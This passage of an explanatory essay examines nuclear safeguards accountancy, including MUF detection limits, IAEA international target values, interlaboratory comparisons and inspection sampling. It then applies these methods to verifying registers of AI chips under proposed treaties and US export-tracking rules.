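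The calculation also omits waste. In 2003, Japan tried to explain a cumulative shortfall of 206 kg at its older Tokai reprocessing plant, nearly 3% of all the plutonium the plant was estimated to have processed. Lyman reports that Japan attributed 106 kg to liquid waste, 12 kg to the metal cladding of the fuel and 29 kg to radioactive decay, which left 59 kg unexplained. If the invented plant lost the same share of its plutonium to liquid waste, about 1.5%, it would lose 120 kg a year. The target values for this waste have systematic errors of 5% for sampling and 7% for analysis, which combine to 8.6%, or 10 kg. Including this error would raise σMUF from 25.4 kg to 27.5 kg.

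Hold-up, the material left in equipment after cleaning, is harder to allow for because it can build up for years. At a mixed-oxide fuel plant in Tokaimura, powder stuck to the inside of the gloveboxes, and by 1994 the plant's MUF had reached about 69 kg. The operator's instrument for measuring the hold-up in place had an uncertainty of about 15%, or 10 kg. According to Lyman, the IAEA therefore could not exclude, with 95% confidence, that a significant quantity was missing. The operator removed and cleaned the old gloveboxes and installed new ones at a cost of $100 million, and said in November 1996 that it had reduced the MUF to less than 10 kg.

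The systematic error of product sampling, which has no target value yet, would also add to the total. An error of 0.1% would come to 8 kg and raise σMUF to about 27 kg. The 25.4 kg figure is therefore a best case for a plant that meets the target values and keeps its calibrations all year.

### Comparison with the expected balance accuracy

σMUF can be calculated directly by multiplying the amount of material by the expected balance accuracy (δE), the IAEA's standard from the 1970s. According to the IAEA's glossary, the δE values are based on operating experience at bulk handling plants and are achievable in normal operation. The last column below gives the amount of material at which 3.29 × σMUF equals one significant quantity, so that the test would detect the loss of that quantity 95% of the time. The amounts are calculated for low-enriched uranium in the three kinds of uranium plant and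 for plutonium in the stores.

| Type of facility | δE | Largest amount for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment | 0.2% | 11,400 kg of uranium-235 |
| Uranium fuel fabrication | 0.3% | 7,600 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium fuel fabrication | 0.5% | 490 kg of plutonium |
| Uranium reprocessing | 0.8% | 2,850 kg of uranium-235 |
| Plutonium reprocessing | 1% | 240 kg of plutonium |
| Separate scrap store | 4% | 61 kg of plutonium |
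| Separate waste store | 25% | 10 kg of plutonium |

At large uranium plants, the smallest loss that can be reliably detected can also exceed a significant quantity. A factory that makes 1,000 tonnes of fuel a year with 4% uranium-235 handles 40,000 kg of uranium-235. If σMUF is 0.3% of that throughput, or 120 kg, a loss must reach 395 kg, more than five significant quantities, to have a 95% chance of detection. But this uranium would need further enrichment before anyone could use it in a weapon, whereas plutonium oxide needs only a few weeks of processing.

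For the plutonium plant, δE gives σMUF = 80 kg, about three times the 25.4 kg that the target values give. The test would then detect an 8 kg loss 6% of the time, and a loss would have to reach 263 kg to be detected 95% of the time.

Marvin Miller of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same calculation for Rokkasho in a 1990 paper that Lyman revisits, and got 246 kg. Lyman takes this as the loss needed to conclude with 95% certainty that a diversion had occurred. Strictly, it is the loss that would set off the alarm 95% of the time, with the alarm threshold at half that, 123 kg.

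Part of the gap between 25.4 kg and 80 kg comes from errors the calculation leaves out, since δE reflects whole balances at working plants, including their inventories and waste. But those errors would have to come to 76 kg to explain the whole gap, far more than the 10 kg estimated for liquid waste. Most of the gap probably reflects better measurement since the 1970s. This improvement raises the chance of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity only from 6% to 9%.

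### Checking the operator's declarations

Testing material unaccounted for (MUF) can't reveal a diversion concealed by falsified declarations (a "diversion into D"), so the inspector also has to compare their own measurements with the operator's declarations. The target values help the inspector judge how large a difference measurement error alone could produce.

Suppose a store has 1,000 cans of plutonium oxide, each containing 2 kg of plutonium. At the target values, the total error per can is 0.18% for the operator and 1.1% for the inspector's neutron counter. The difference between the two results has a standard deviation of 1.13%, or 23 g, so an alarm limit of three standard deviations is 68 g. In practice, the IAEA sets its limits with performance values, which it estimates separately for each facility, stratum and measurement method.

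The inspector can't measure every can and needs to know how many to choose. The IAEA's basic formula is

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

rounded up, where N is the number of cans, β the accepted chance of missing the diversion, and D the smallest number of cans that must be short for 8 kg to be missing. (This D is a number of cans and has nothing to do with "diversion into D".) If the diverter empties whole cans, four are enough. For a 90% chance of selecting at least one of them, the inspector has to check 1,000 × (1 − 0.1^(1/4)) = 438 cans.

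A diverter who takes less from each can has to open more of them, which makes them easier to find but harder to recognise:

| Amount taken from each can | Cans short | Cans to check | Method that can recognise the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 kg (all of it) | 4 | 438 | Quick radiation check |
| 200 g | 40 | 56 | Neutron counter |
| 40 g | 200 | 12 | Laboratory analysis |

The neutron counter would flag a can that is 40 g short only about one time in nine. If the inspector's laboratory has the same errors as the operator's, the standard deviation of the difference between their results is 5 g and the limit is 15 g, so the inspector's laboratory would almost certainly detect the shortfall. The inspector therefore uses the cheapest method on the most cans and the most accurate method on the fewest. The IAEA also uses lower verification levels of 50% and 20%, for which the formula gives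 160 and 55 cans in the first row.

Comparing the operator's and inspector's values for each can also removes the effect of variation between cans. The IAEA (1982) explained in a statistical manual that it doesn't matter which cans the inspector chooses, as long as the operator has measured each of them. If the operator has no separate value for each can, the inspector has to estimate the total from the sample alone, and the variation between cans becomes another source of error. If both laboratories analyse portions of the same sample, the sampling error also cancels out of the difference, but the comparison can no longer show whether the sample was unrepresentative.

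A diverter could take 8 g from every can. This is below the 15 g limit, so the laboratory would usually miss it in any one can. The inspector therefore averages the differences between the declared and measured values and multiplies by the number of cans. The result, called the D statistic, estimates the total discrepancy. With 12 laboratory results, its standard deviation is about 3.1 kg, and a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would detect the 8 kg loss 82% of the time.

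This works for a store with 2,000 kg of plutonium, but the same problem returns as the amount grows. For the plant's whole annual output of 8,000 kg, the systematic errors of the two laboratories come to 11.5 kg, and a loss has to reach 38 kg to be detected with 95% probability.

The diverter can also split the theft, with 4 kg appearing in MUF and 4 kg hidden by false declarations. Inspectors can look for both at once by subtracting D from MUF, which gives roughly the MUF that their own measurements would have produced. The IAEA also warns that an operator can hide a loss by changing entries that nobody has verified, such as waste discards, to bring MUF to a convenient value. Evaluators call these entries "MUF tuners".

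### Achievable and required precision

The target values are uncertainties that typical laboratories can achieve. A user of measurements could instead work out the largest uncertainty acceptable for the decision that the results have to support. Metrologists call this upper limit the "target measurement uncertainty", which is easy to confuse with an international target value.

For the plutonium plant, detecting a loss of 8 kg with 95% probability and a 5% false alarm rate requires a σMUF of no more than 8 / 3.29 = 2.4 kg, or 0.03% of the throughput. The target values give a σMUF of 0.32%, about ten times as much. Random errors alone use up most of the 2.4 kg, leaving about 1 kg, or 0.013% of the throughput, for all the systematic errors together. The smallest systematic error in the tables for any chemical analysis is 0.05%.

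With the same batch size and measurement errors, a plant that handles up to about 740 kg of plutonium a year would meet the 95% requirement for detecting the loss of a significant quantity. A plant that handles more can meet every target value and still fall short of that requirement.

The precision required to detect a diversion would make a poor target for laboratories. If no instrument can reach it, every laboratory fails, and the IAEA can't tell a careless laboratory from a good one, as it can with the target values.

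The drawback is that readers may take "meets the international target values" to mean that the plant's accounts could reveal a theft. Miller's answer was to treat the detection goals as performance criteria for effective safeguards, even where plants could not meet them. The IAEA once used a compromise, the "accountancy verification goal", which set the amount to be detected at what accountancy could detect at a given plant. Lyman reports that the term does not appear in the IAEA's 1991 inspection criteria. He says some saw the omission as an attempt to raise standards, but it could also hide how poorly accountancy performs.

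The criticism is partly justified, because the tables don't show how much material a plant could lose unnoticed. Changing the target values wouldn't fix this, but the IAEA could publish the detectable loss for each type and size of plant alongside them, using the kind of calculation shown here.

The IAEA still sets goals based on purpose, but for its inspection work as a whole. According to its glossary, a performance target can specify the probability of detecting the diversion of one significant quantity within a given period. Inspectors can combine accountancy with other measures to meet such a target.

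### What inspectors use besides accountancy

Large plants need safeguards besides material accounting. Cameras and seals can show that someone has opened a container or used an exit, and their sensitivity doesn't depend on how much plutonium the plant processes. At plants with large amounts of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, inspectors may be present continuously, watch key operations and record the operating data themselves. They also check that the plant matches its declared design, with no hidden pipes bypassing the measuring points. Some inspections are unannounced, and inspectors may visit several plants at the same time so that one can't lend material to another to cover a shortage.

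Cameras and seals have weaknesses too. A camera can fail, a seal doesn't show what was in the can when the inspector sealed it, and someone could tamper with either. Neither can show how much material is missing, which is one reason Lyman wants the IAEA to keep improving basic accountancy.

A broken feed pipe at an accountancy tank in Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant leaked 83 cubic metres of solution containing an estimated 190 kg of plutonium. Several safety indicators were malfunctioning, and the first sign of trouble came in March 2005, when the plant's material accountants noticed an unusual difference between the amount of plutonium that should have arrived and the amount measured. By then the leak was about eight months old.

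A loss of 190 kg is more than twice the 84 kg that an annual balance would detect 95% of the time in the invented plant. Monthly balances should have revealed it much sooner, because an even leak would have lost about 24 kg a month, more than ten times the monthly σMUF of 2.2 kg. In 2001, officials from Thorp's operator and Euratom had described near-real-time accountancy there as "fully operational". After the leak, the operator said its accountancy system was designed to provide overall balances, not to track material in near real time.

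## How plants and laboratories perform against the values

The best evidence of how well plants measure is the IAEA's database of paired operator and inspector results, but the IAEA keeps it confidential. *A study on the benefits of support*, by Lim and Song, lists the inspection data that the agency evaluates: sample results from its own and partner laboratories, inspectors' readings from outside containers, and inspectors' weight and volume measurements.

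National authorities hold similar data for their own plants. The published account by 原 and colleagues of Japan's evaluation mentions only the kinds of change Japan proposed, such as new values, footnotes on measuring time and additional instruments, and gives no error estimates. Lim and Song wrote in 2021 that South Korea had no quantitative standards for analysing nuclear material and planned to base them on the new target values.

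Outsiders must therefore rely on reports from individual sites and on interlaboratory comparisons, in which an organiser sends the same material to many laboratories and checks their results against a reference value it has determined separately.

### Comparisons on dissolved spent fuel

ESARDA's working group on destructive analysis began planning a test of isotope dilution in 1977. A few weeks before the test samples were to be shipped, chemists noticed solid particles containing plutonium in samples of reprocessing solution. The organisers thought it very unlikely that their own samples were uneven, but the group decided to make new ones because participants could have blamed the samples for a bad result.

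The replacement, IDA-80, used solution taken from the Karlsruhe reprocessing plant in February 1980. De Bievre, Gallet and colleagues (1984) report in *The IDA-80 Measurement Evaluation Programme on Mass Spectrometric Isotope Dilution Analysis* that they filtered it and found 0.07% of the plutonium in the residue. Reference laboratories in Belgium and the United States then spent several person-years preparing the samples and determining the correct values. The uncertainties of these values were much smaller than the spread between participants' results.

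Participants received some samples of the plant solution already spiked with a known amount of a rare isotope, and others that they had to spike themselves. A laboratory that did well only on the already spiked samples probably had a problem with its spiking. Samples of a synthetic solution without fission products showed how much the impurities in real spent fuel affected the results.

Beyrich, Golly and Spannagel (1985) compiled more than 2,000 determinations in *The IDA-80 Measurement Evaluation Programme on Mass Spectrometric Isotope Dilution Analysis*. Their list of participants has 33 entries, from Leningrad to São Paulo. They wanted to describe the "state of practice" but warned that the choice of outlier test makes any such result partly arbitrary.

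REIMEP-17, a later comparison organised by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, scored laboratories directly against the target values. Nine laboratories submitted results in 2013, including the IAEA's laboratories in Austria and Japan and the Euratom laboratories at the Sellafield and La Hague reprocessing sites. One laboratory analysed two sets of samples, so there were ten sets of results. Three other laboratories withdrew and a fourth never reported, according to *REIMEP-17*, the report to participants from the centre's institute for reference materials (JRC-IRMM).

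Jakopič, Aregbe and colleagues (2015), in *Results of the REIMEP-17 interlaboratory comparison*, describe the two test solutions. One had the concentrations of undiluted spent fuel solution, about 200 mg of uranium and 2 mg of plutonium per gram. The other was 400 times more dilute. The organisers gave each result two scores:

z = (result − reference value) / target value

zeta = (result − reference value) / √(u_lab² + u_ref²)

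Here u_lab is the laboratory's stated uncertainty and u_ref is the uncertainty of the reference value. The z-score compares the laboratory's error with the target value, and the zeta-score compares it with the uncertainty the laboratory stated. Both scores are satisfactory between −2 and 2 and unsatisfactory below −3 or above 3. The target for uranium and plutonium content was 0.28%, so a satisfactory z-score meant a result within 0.56% of the reference value. The reference values had standard uncertainties of 0.05% or less.

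For uranium in the undiluted solution, six of the ten sets were satisfactory on both scores. One laboratory's result was too far from the reference value. Two others failed on zeta because they stated too small an uncertainty. Jakopič and colleagues suspect these two reported only the scatter of repeated measurements. For plutonium, only four sets were satisfactory on both scores.

Laboratories had more trouble with the dilute solution. Three did not analyse it, because it held too little uranium and plutonium to be a routine sample for them. Of the seven remaining sets of results, only two were satisfactory for plutonium. One laboratory reported about a hundred times the true plutonium content, perhaps because of contamination or a calculation error. Another reported only that the content was below 0.2 micromoles per gram, a limit nearly nine times the true value.

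Laboratories did much better on the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238. In the undiluted solution, one set of results was about 0.8% off and failed. The laboratories that used thermal ionisation mass spectrometry and measured until the whole sample had evaporated did very well. In the dilute solution, all but one of the results were satisfactory.

Jakopič and colleagues conclude that laboratories can achieve the target values in ordinary practice. The results support this conclusion for isotope ratios and, less firmly, for uranium content. The support is weak for plutonium content, and the results for dilute plutonium are evidence against the conclusion.

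A single satisfactory score is also weak evidence that a laboratory meets the target value. If errors are normally distributed, a laboratory that exactly meets the target gets a satisfactory z-score, between −2 and 2, about 95% of the time. A laboratory with twice the target error gets one 68% of the time, and a laboratory with three times the target error about half the time. Repeated rounds distinguish these laboratories better. Over four independent rounds, the laboratory that meets the target has an 83% chance of a satisfactory score every time, compared with 22% for the laboratory with twice the error.

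### Pellets, nitrates and routine testing

The IAEA tests its partner laboratories in the Nuclear Material Round Robin. Morales-Arteaga and Thomas (2022), in *NWAL Validation report for U Assay by Potentiometric Titration*, report the 2019 results for Savannah River National Laboratory in South Carolina. The laboratory received a uranium fuel pellet and dried nitrate samples containing uranium and plutonium. For the pellet, its z-scores were 0.60 for titration and −0.03 for isotope dilution. For the nitrate samples, its z-scores for isotope dilution were −0.96 for uranium and 0.14 for plutonium.

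The two pellet scores imply a reference value of about 88.07% uranium, so the titration result of 88.17% was about 0.1% too high in relative terms, which is within the target total of 0.14%. The laboratory estimated its uncertainty for a single titration result at 0.145%, close to the target. For plutonium it stated an uncertainty of 0.37%, which exceeds the 0.28% target for isotope dilution in a glove box, even with diluted samples, although its measured value was close to the reference.

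The IAEA's evaluation averaged two results for each measurement and took the standard uncertainty of the average to be that of a single result divided by √2. This is correct only if all of the error is random. If part of it is systematic, the calculated uncertainty is too small, and the zeta-score makes the laboratory's stated uncertainty look less realistic than it was.

The US Department of Energy requires its facilities to take part in measurement comparisons. *Safeguards Measurement Evaluation Program* (Srinivasan, Mathew and colleagues, 2007) describes one that New Brunswick Laboratory ran for this purpose. Department laboratories normally analysed the samples every quarter, and other laboratories once or twice a year. The 2006–07 round covered only uranium, because New Brunswick's plutonium laboratories were not operating. The participants included Los Alamos, the Savannah River Site,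 a Japanese laboratory at Tokai and the British plant of the enrichment company Urenco.

The evaluators checked the accuracy and precision of the results against the 2000 target values. A laboratory that missed them might have to review its methods, revise its procedures or retrain its staff. The evaluators removed a result as an outlier only if at least two statistical tests flagged it at the 99% level and a person then reviewed it.

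The size of the bias that such a programme can detect depends on how often a laboratory takes part. Suppose a laboratory's titrations average 0.10% above the reference value on one day and 0.02% below it on another. If this difference is statistically significant, the evaluators have in effect only two independent results. Their mean is 0.04% high, with a standard uncertainty of 0.06%. For two results, the 95% interval is 12.71 times the standard uncertainty, or ±0.76%. That is more than five times the target total for titration, so a bias of 0.5% could go unnoticed. Measuring on more days quickly narrows the interval, which is a reason for quarterly participation.

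The most recent public claims come from the Joint Research Centre's laboratory in Karlsruhe. *The Joint Research Centre’s Expertise in Nuclear Safeguards Sample Analysis* (2025) attributes the laboratory's consistently top results in comparisons to quality control, staff training and investment in instruments. It cites a blind IAEA comparison from 2021, the IAEA's 2022 round robin and the 17th uranium round of EQRAIN, a French comparison programme for nuclear laboratories. The Joint Research Centre also says that evaluations have always placed its analytical service among the top 5% of performers.

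The Karlsruhe laboratory reported this rank itself, and a rank doesn't show whether a laboratory met a target value, because it only compares laboratories with each other. It does suggest that the Karlsruhe laboratory is better than the typical laboratory for which the IAEA sets the values.

### Instruments at working plants

Laboratories receive samples for comparisons, but many safeguards measurements take place at the plant. At La Hague, analysts from the Joint Research Centre run a Euratom laboratory that has handled about 15,000 samples in more than two decades. It uses a hybrid K-edge instrument, which measures uranium and plutonium in solution with X-rays. The centre says the uncertainties at concentrations above 0.5 g per litre are below 1% and "well within" the target values.

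Whether this is true depends on the element and the concentration. For plutonium in dissolved spent fuel, the 2022 target total is 0.94%, so 1% is roughly the limit. For uranium in the same solution the target is 0.28%, and an uncertainty of 0.9% is about three times that. For uranium solutions between 1 and 50 g per litre, the target for X-ray fluorescence is 2.8%, which an uncertainty of 1% meets easily. The claim is therefore evidence that the instrument performs well on dilute uranium, but not that it meets the stricter target for concentrated uranium.

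The laboratory calibrates the X-ray instrument with solutions it has analysed by isotope dilution, a method it also uses to settle disagreements with the operator. Isotope dilution is more accurate than the X-ray measurement, with uncertainties of around 0.1% according to the centre, but any lasting bias in it would carry over to the X-ray results.

COMPUCEA, the portable system for measuring uranium content and enrichment, is in regular use at the fuel factories in Västerås, Sweden, and Juzbado, Spain. Specialists from Karlsruhe operate it there while IAEA and Euratom inspectors verify the stock. This shows that inspectors trust the system outside the laboratory, but it is weaker evidence that a typical inspector would reach the target values with it, because the operators come from the institute that developed the method.

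The public figures for neutron counting are older. Ensslin, Langner and colleagues estimated in *Some Target Assay Uncertainties for Passive Neutron Coincidence Counting* (1990) that users of ordinary coincidence counters had achieved total uncertainties of 1% to 2% for pure plutonium oxide, 3% to 10% for impure oxide, and 10% to 100% for waste that gives off many extra neutrons through alpha particles. Random counting error was only about 0.5% for oxide in a 300-second measurement. Most of the rest came from properties of the material, such as density, moisture and impurities, so counting for longer would have helped little. Ensslin and colleagues expected better instruments to reduce the uncertainty for impure oxide to 1% to 3%, but they expected no improvement for the waste.

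Comparisons are harder to organise for these measurements than for laboratory analysis, because a can of plutonium oxide or a waste drum is much harder to send around than a few milligrams of dried nitrate. The instruments also need reference items that resemble the material in the plant. At the 2013 workshop that Aregbe and colleagues report on, Piotr Szymanski of the European Commission said that the lack of such standards can be a problem for calibration.

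### Where the evidence is strong and where it is thin

Laboratories meet the target values most reliably for isotope ratios. Titration of pure uranium also appears to meet them, although the public evidence is limited to one good result from 2019 and a target unchanged since 1993. Isotope dilution usually meets them for uranium but less often for plutonium.

Weighing probably meets its target values too, although none of the comparisons above tested it. The targets for electronic balances have become stricter since 1993, and an operator can check a balance with certified weights at any time.

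The comparisons also did not test sampling or the measurement of tank volume, because every participant received a finished sample. For the input of the invented reprocessing plant, isotope dilution accounts for 0.2² / (0.1² + 0.2² + 0.2²) = 44% of the systematic variance. Volume and sampling account for the other 56%, which would remain untested even if every laboratory passed every comparison.

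Dilute solutions, scrap and waste are hard to measure accurately. Laboratories struggled with the dilute plutonium in REIMEP-17, and neutron counts of waste depend heavily on what else is in the drum. The target values for scrap and waste are therefore loose, so a plant can meet them and still know little about how much nuclear material its waste contains. Hold-up is also hard to measure, as experience at the Tokaimura plant showed, and the gamma-ray table gives no target value for it.

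### What a site does when a method misses its value

A plant can't always replace a method that misses its target value. According to the Savannah River Site's *Applicability of International and DOE Target Values to ALD Destructive Measurement Applications* (2002), whether a target value applies depends on the material the site is processing and the purpose of the measurement. The site treats the values as a general benchmark for acceptable performance. In some cases it accepts methods that the tables don't list, or listed methods with larger uncertainties than the target.

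Whether this is reasonable depends on the effect on the material balance. Suppose a plant's balance has a standard deviation of 3 kg, and the plant also discards 2 kg of plutonium in waste drums. If the systematic error for the drums is 25%, five times the target, it contributes 0.5 kg, and the standard deviation rises only to 3.04 kg. If instead the systematic error on 1,000 kg of product is 0.2%, twice the target, the standard deviation rises to about 3.5 kg.

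This reasoning has a limit, because an operator can hide a loss of material in poorly measured waste. If a site accepts a poor method for measuring its waste, it also needs to control how much material it declares as waste.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Evaluation of Safeguards Measurement Performances against the International Target Values* describes a more systematic approach. In preparation for the 2020 revision, the project set out to assess every technique in the tables against its target value and identify those for which better performance was either "available" or "required". Better performance is available if laboratories already beat the target, which is an argument for tightening it. If better performance is required, the plant needs a different method or more development work.

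### Are the values circular?

The IAEA derives most target values from the past performance of plants and inspectors. Typical plants should therefore meet them, and they do, but this is weak evidence that their measurements are good.

Suppose the IAEA based a value on ten laboratories, of which eight have a standard deviation of 0.2% and two have 0.5%. The combined standard deviation is √((8 × 0.2² + 2 × 0.5²) / 10) = 0.29%. If this became the target, the eight better laboratories would already meet it, and could increase their standard deviations by about 40% and still meet it. If the analysts instead removed the other two laboratories as outliers, the target would be 0.2%. The pass rate therefore depends partly on how the analysts treat outliers, an arbitrariness that Beyrich and colleagues warned of.

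Revisions can add to the circularity, because the experts can loosen a value when new data show that plants miss it. A hybrid K-edge instrument with an uncertainty of 0.9% for plutonium would have failed the 1993 standard but passes the current one. The change may well be right if the 1993 value was too optimistic, but it means that meeting the target is not independent evidence of the instrument's quality.

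The objection is weaker for comparisons between plants. A plant's poor performance in 2026 can't change a value fixed in 2022, and a plant with three times the typical error will stand out however the IAEA calculated that typical error. Comparisons with reference materials also measure errors against a correct value that does not come from the IAEA's database. If one laboratory reports a hundred times too much plutonium, or two others understate their uncertainty, those are failures regardless of how the target was set.

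The circularity does mislead when someone takes "meets the target values" to mean "accurate enough", which the detection calculations contradict for a large plant.

### Do laboratories take special care with test samples?

Laboratories know that a comparison sample is a test, and a good result can win them a contract or a qualification. They may give it their best technician and more time than an ordinary sample. At Savannah River, the 2019 round was the final test for qualifying titration and isotope dilution for the IAEA's network. Two technicians analysed the samples on two days, using the purest chemicals available.

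The samples may also be easier to measure than real ones. REIMEP-17 left out fission products, one of the main difficulties with spent fuel, so that the samples could be transported. IDA-80 used real plant solution but filtered it first. The filter retained 0.07% of the plutonium, which is about a third of the current target for systematic uncertainty in hot-cell isotope dilution. In a plant, particles like those caught in the filter could end up in one sample and not in the next.

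But special care did not prevent failures in REIMEP-17, where the organisers had asked participants to use their standard procedures. Three of the ten sets of uranium results for the undiluted solution were unsatisfactory on at least one score. Test samples can also be harder to analyse than daily ones; for example, some laboratories declined the dilute solution. A comparison is more like a best case for the analysis than a measure of daily performance, so a failure in it is more informative than a success.

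Comparisons would avoid the problem if laboratories didn't know which samples were tests. The IAEA's 2021 exercise was blind, but "blind" can mean just that the participants didn't know the correct value, which is true of nearly every comparison.

Shipments between plants provide another check on routine measurements, because the sender and the receiver both measure the same material and neither treats it as a test. Raffaele Bencardino of the European Commission explained at the 2013 workshop that evaluating the differences between their results can reveal measurement errors as well as losses. He also warned that these differences are hard to detect if an operator books them under another accounting code.

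This objection applies less to the target values than to the comparisons, because the paired operator and inspector data come from ordinary inspections. An operator declares the contents of a can before knowing whether an inspector will choose it. The inspector's laboratory may still take more care than the operator's, but the differences between their results include the operator's everyday errors, which may not show up in results from comparison samples.

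## Could target values be agreed for counts of AI chips?

Training the largest AI models takes thousands of specialised chips running for months. Governments that wanted to limit or monitor this training could not see it from outside a building, but they could look for the chips, which are physical, expensive and made by only a few companies. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, Taiwan's TSMC made over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023. Several proposals for verifying an AI agreement therefore begin with an account of the chips, just as nuclear safeguards begin with an account of uranium and plutonium.

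### What states would declare

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) describes a treaty under which each state would tell an international organisation the location, technical specifications and unique identifier of every cutting-edge AI chip on its territory. States would also declare the machines that make the chips. Chips would be allowed only in production facilities, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time.

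*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chip makers report how many chips they produce and who buys them to a global registry. Inspectors would compare the entries with factory logs, customs papers and the purchase records of large users. They could also visit data centres and read the identifiers on the chips. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) cites as a precedent the New START treaty, which allowed 18 inspections a year to count such things as the warheads on American and Russian missiles.

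The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), is much stricter. It covers any cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which researchers use as a common unit. States would have to find these clusters, gather them at declared sites and accept continuous verification there. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off.

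### Location rules in the United States

No such treaty exists, but the United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China and is close to requiring checks on where exported chips end up. Eastland reported in December 2026 (*US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*) that congressional leaders had agreed to put the Chip Security Act into the annual defence bill, which Congress had not yet passed. The act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

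*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered to the House in June, shows how this could work, although the final text may differ. Exporters could satisfy the rule with regular audits or inventories at the customer's site, statements from a trusted company that controls the chips, or signals that test a chip's location. The department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. The amendment rules out applying these requirements to chips inside the United States, so the record would not be a complete register of the world's chips or of America's.

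The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) estimates that an earlier version of the bill would need ten more officials and cost the government $12 million by 2031. The industry has disputed whether the tracking is feasible. Its trade association opposed the bill in March 2026, but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately the company could comply. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) reports that Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

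Nvidia has since announced that cloud companies outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips must install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can show a chip's location during a government inspection. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the software currently covers more than 100,000 chips. That is roughly 1% of the world's stock.

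### How many chips matter

Safeguards inspectors look for 8 kg of missing plutonium because a state might make a bomb from that much. A chip agreement would need a similar figure, and the obvious choice is the number of chips needed to train a model that the agreement restricts.

Suppose the limit is 10²⁵ arithmetic operations (FLOP), the level above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision common in training. If it sustains 35% of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, the number of chips is

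10²⁵ / (10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶) ≈ 3,700

Nvidia's newer B200 chip counts as about 2.5 H100s, so about 1,500 of them would be enough. At eight chips per server, that is fewer than 200 servers.

This "significant quantity" of chips is less fixed than the 8 kg used for plutonium. Someone who can wait a year needs only about 900 H100s, while with a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, training in 90 days takes 37,000. Training also doesn't use up the chips, so a state that hides 3,700 H100s could train a new model of this size every 90 days until they wear out.

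The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100s is far below this quantity, because 16 chips would need about 57 years to do 10²⁵ operations. But a state could still keep 3,700 chips in 232 clusters too small for the treaty to cover, although it would have to link them over long distances to train one model.

### Chips as countable items

Chips are separate objects with serial numbers, so inspectors could count them exactly, just as they can count fuel assemblies in a reactor pool. A target value in the usual form would be 0/0%.

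A register can still be wrong, because it may list chips that are somewhere else or give the wrong model. If 1,000 entries say H100 but the racks hold the older A100, the count is correct but the computing power is overstated. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware, counts an A100 as about 0.3 of an H100 in *Diversion and resale* (2026). On that conversion, the site would have about 685 fewer H100-equivalents than the register shows.

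A serial number can also be on the wrong object. In written testimony to a committee of the House of Representatives, Allen cites a December 2024 investigation by the news site The Information into smugglers who had sent servers to China. When the smugglers heard that an inspection was coming, they copied the serial numbers of the smuggled servers and attached them to other servers, so an inspector who only read the labels would have found every server on the list.

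Modern AI chips allow a better check because they can prove their identity cryptographically. The inspector's computer sends a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key. Unlike a label, which is easy to copy, the key should be impossible to copy without breaking into the chip.

Records also go out of date as chips fail and operators replace them. The documentation for Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database puts the typical life of a chip at three to six years, which is an assumption about retirement, not a measured failure rate. With that lifespan, a steady stock of 100,000 chips would lose between 17,000 and 33,000 a year. A register that removes chips one month late would list 1,400 to 2,800 that are no longer in use. This error is systematic because it always overstates the count. A fast-growing stock has a smaller share of old chips, so it would lose a smaller share each year.

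An operator could also hide a diversion in its scrapping records, as it could in poorly measured waste at a plutonium plant. It could send 3,700 working chips abroad and record them as broken. The total might not look suspicious, because 3,700 is only 11% to 22% of the chips that the stock would lose in a year anyway. Inspectors would have to see the dead chips, which is a reason for the elimination facilities in the 2023 proposal.

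### Checking a sample

Inspectors don't need to check every chip to test a register. The IAEA's formula for choosing cans of plutonium oxide, n = N × (1 − β^(1/D)), works for chips as well, with N as the number of declared chips and D as the number of false entries. If 1,000 of 100,000 entries are false and the accepted chance of missing them all (β) is 5%, then

n = 100,000 × (1 − 0.05^(1/1,000)) ≈ 300

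300 random checks have a 95% chance of finding at least one false entry. If 3,700 entries are false, 81 checks are enough. If those 3,700 are in a register of 5 million chips, the inspector needs about 4,050 checks, which is still less than 0.1% of the list.

The difficulty is that the formula assumes the inspector picks chips at random from the whole list. Suppose the 100,000 chips are in 100 data centres of 1,000 each, and the 1,000 false entries are all the chips listed at one data centre, which have been removed. A random sample of 300 chips would take the inspector to about 95 of the 100 sites. An inspector who instead checks 100 chips at each of three random sites has only a 3% chance of choosing the empty one. If the false entries were spread evenly, ten to a site, the same three visits would find at least one about 96% of the time. A diverter who knows that inspectors visit few sites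 will therefore concentrate the false entries.

The calculation also assumes that an honest register contains no mistakes. If 0.5% of the entries are wrong by mistake, 300 checks will find at least one bad entry 78% of the time, even if nobody has diverted anything. The inspector therefore has to judge whether there are more bad entries than honest mistakes would explain, as with material unaccounted for (MUF). With 1,000 checks and an alarm at ten or more bad entries, an honest register triggers the alarm about 3% of the time. A register with 1,000 false entries on top of the honest mistakes triggers it 93% of the time. If the honest error rate were 5%, detecting the same 1,000 false entries with similar confidence would take more than 5,000 checks.

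A target value for chip counts would give the share of register entries that a competent operator gets wrong, instead of a standard deviation. Inspectors could use it to plan their samples, and an operator whose error rate was ten times higher would have to explain why.

### Checking location from a distance

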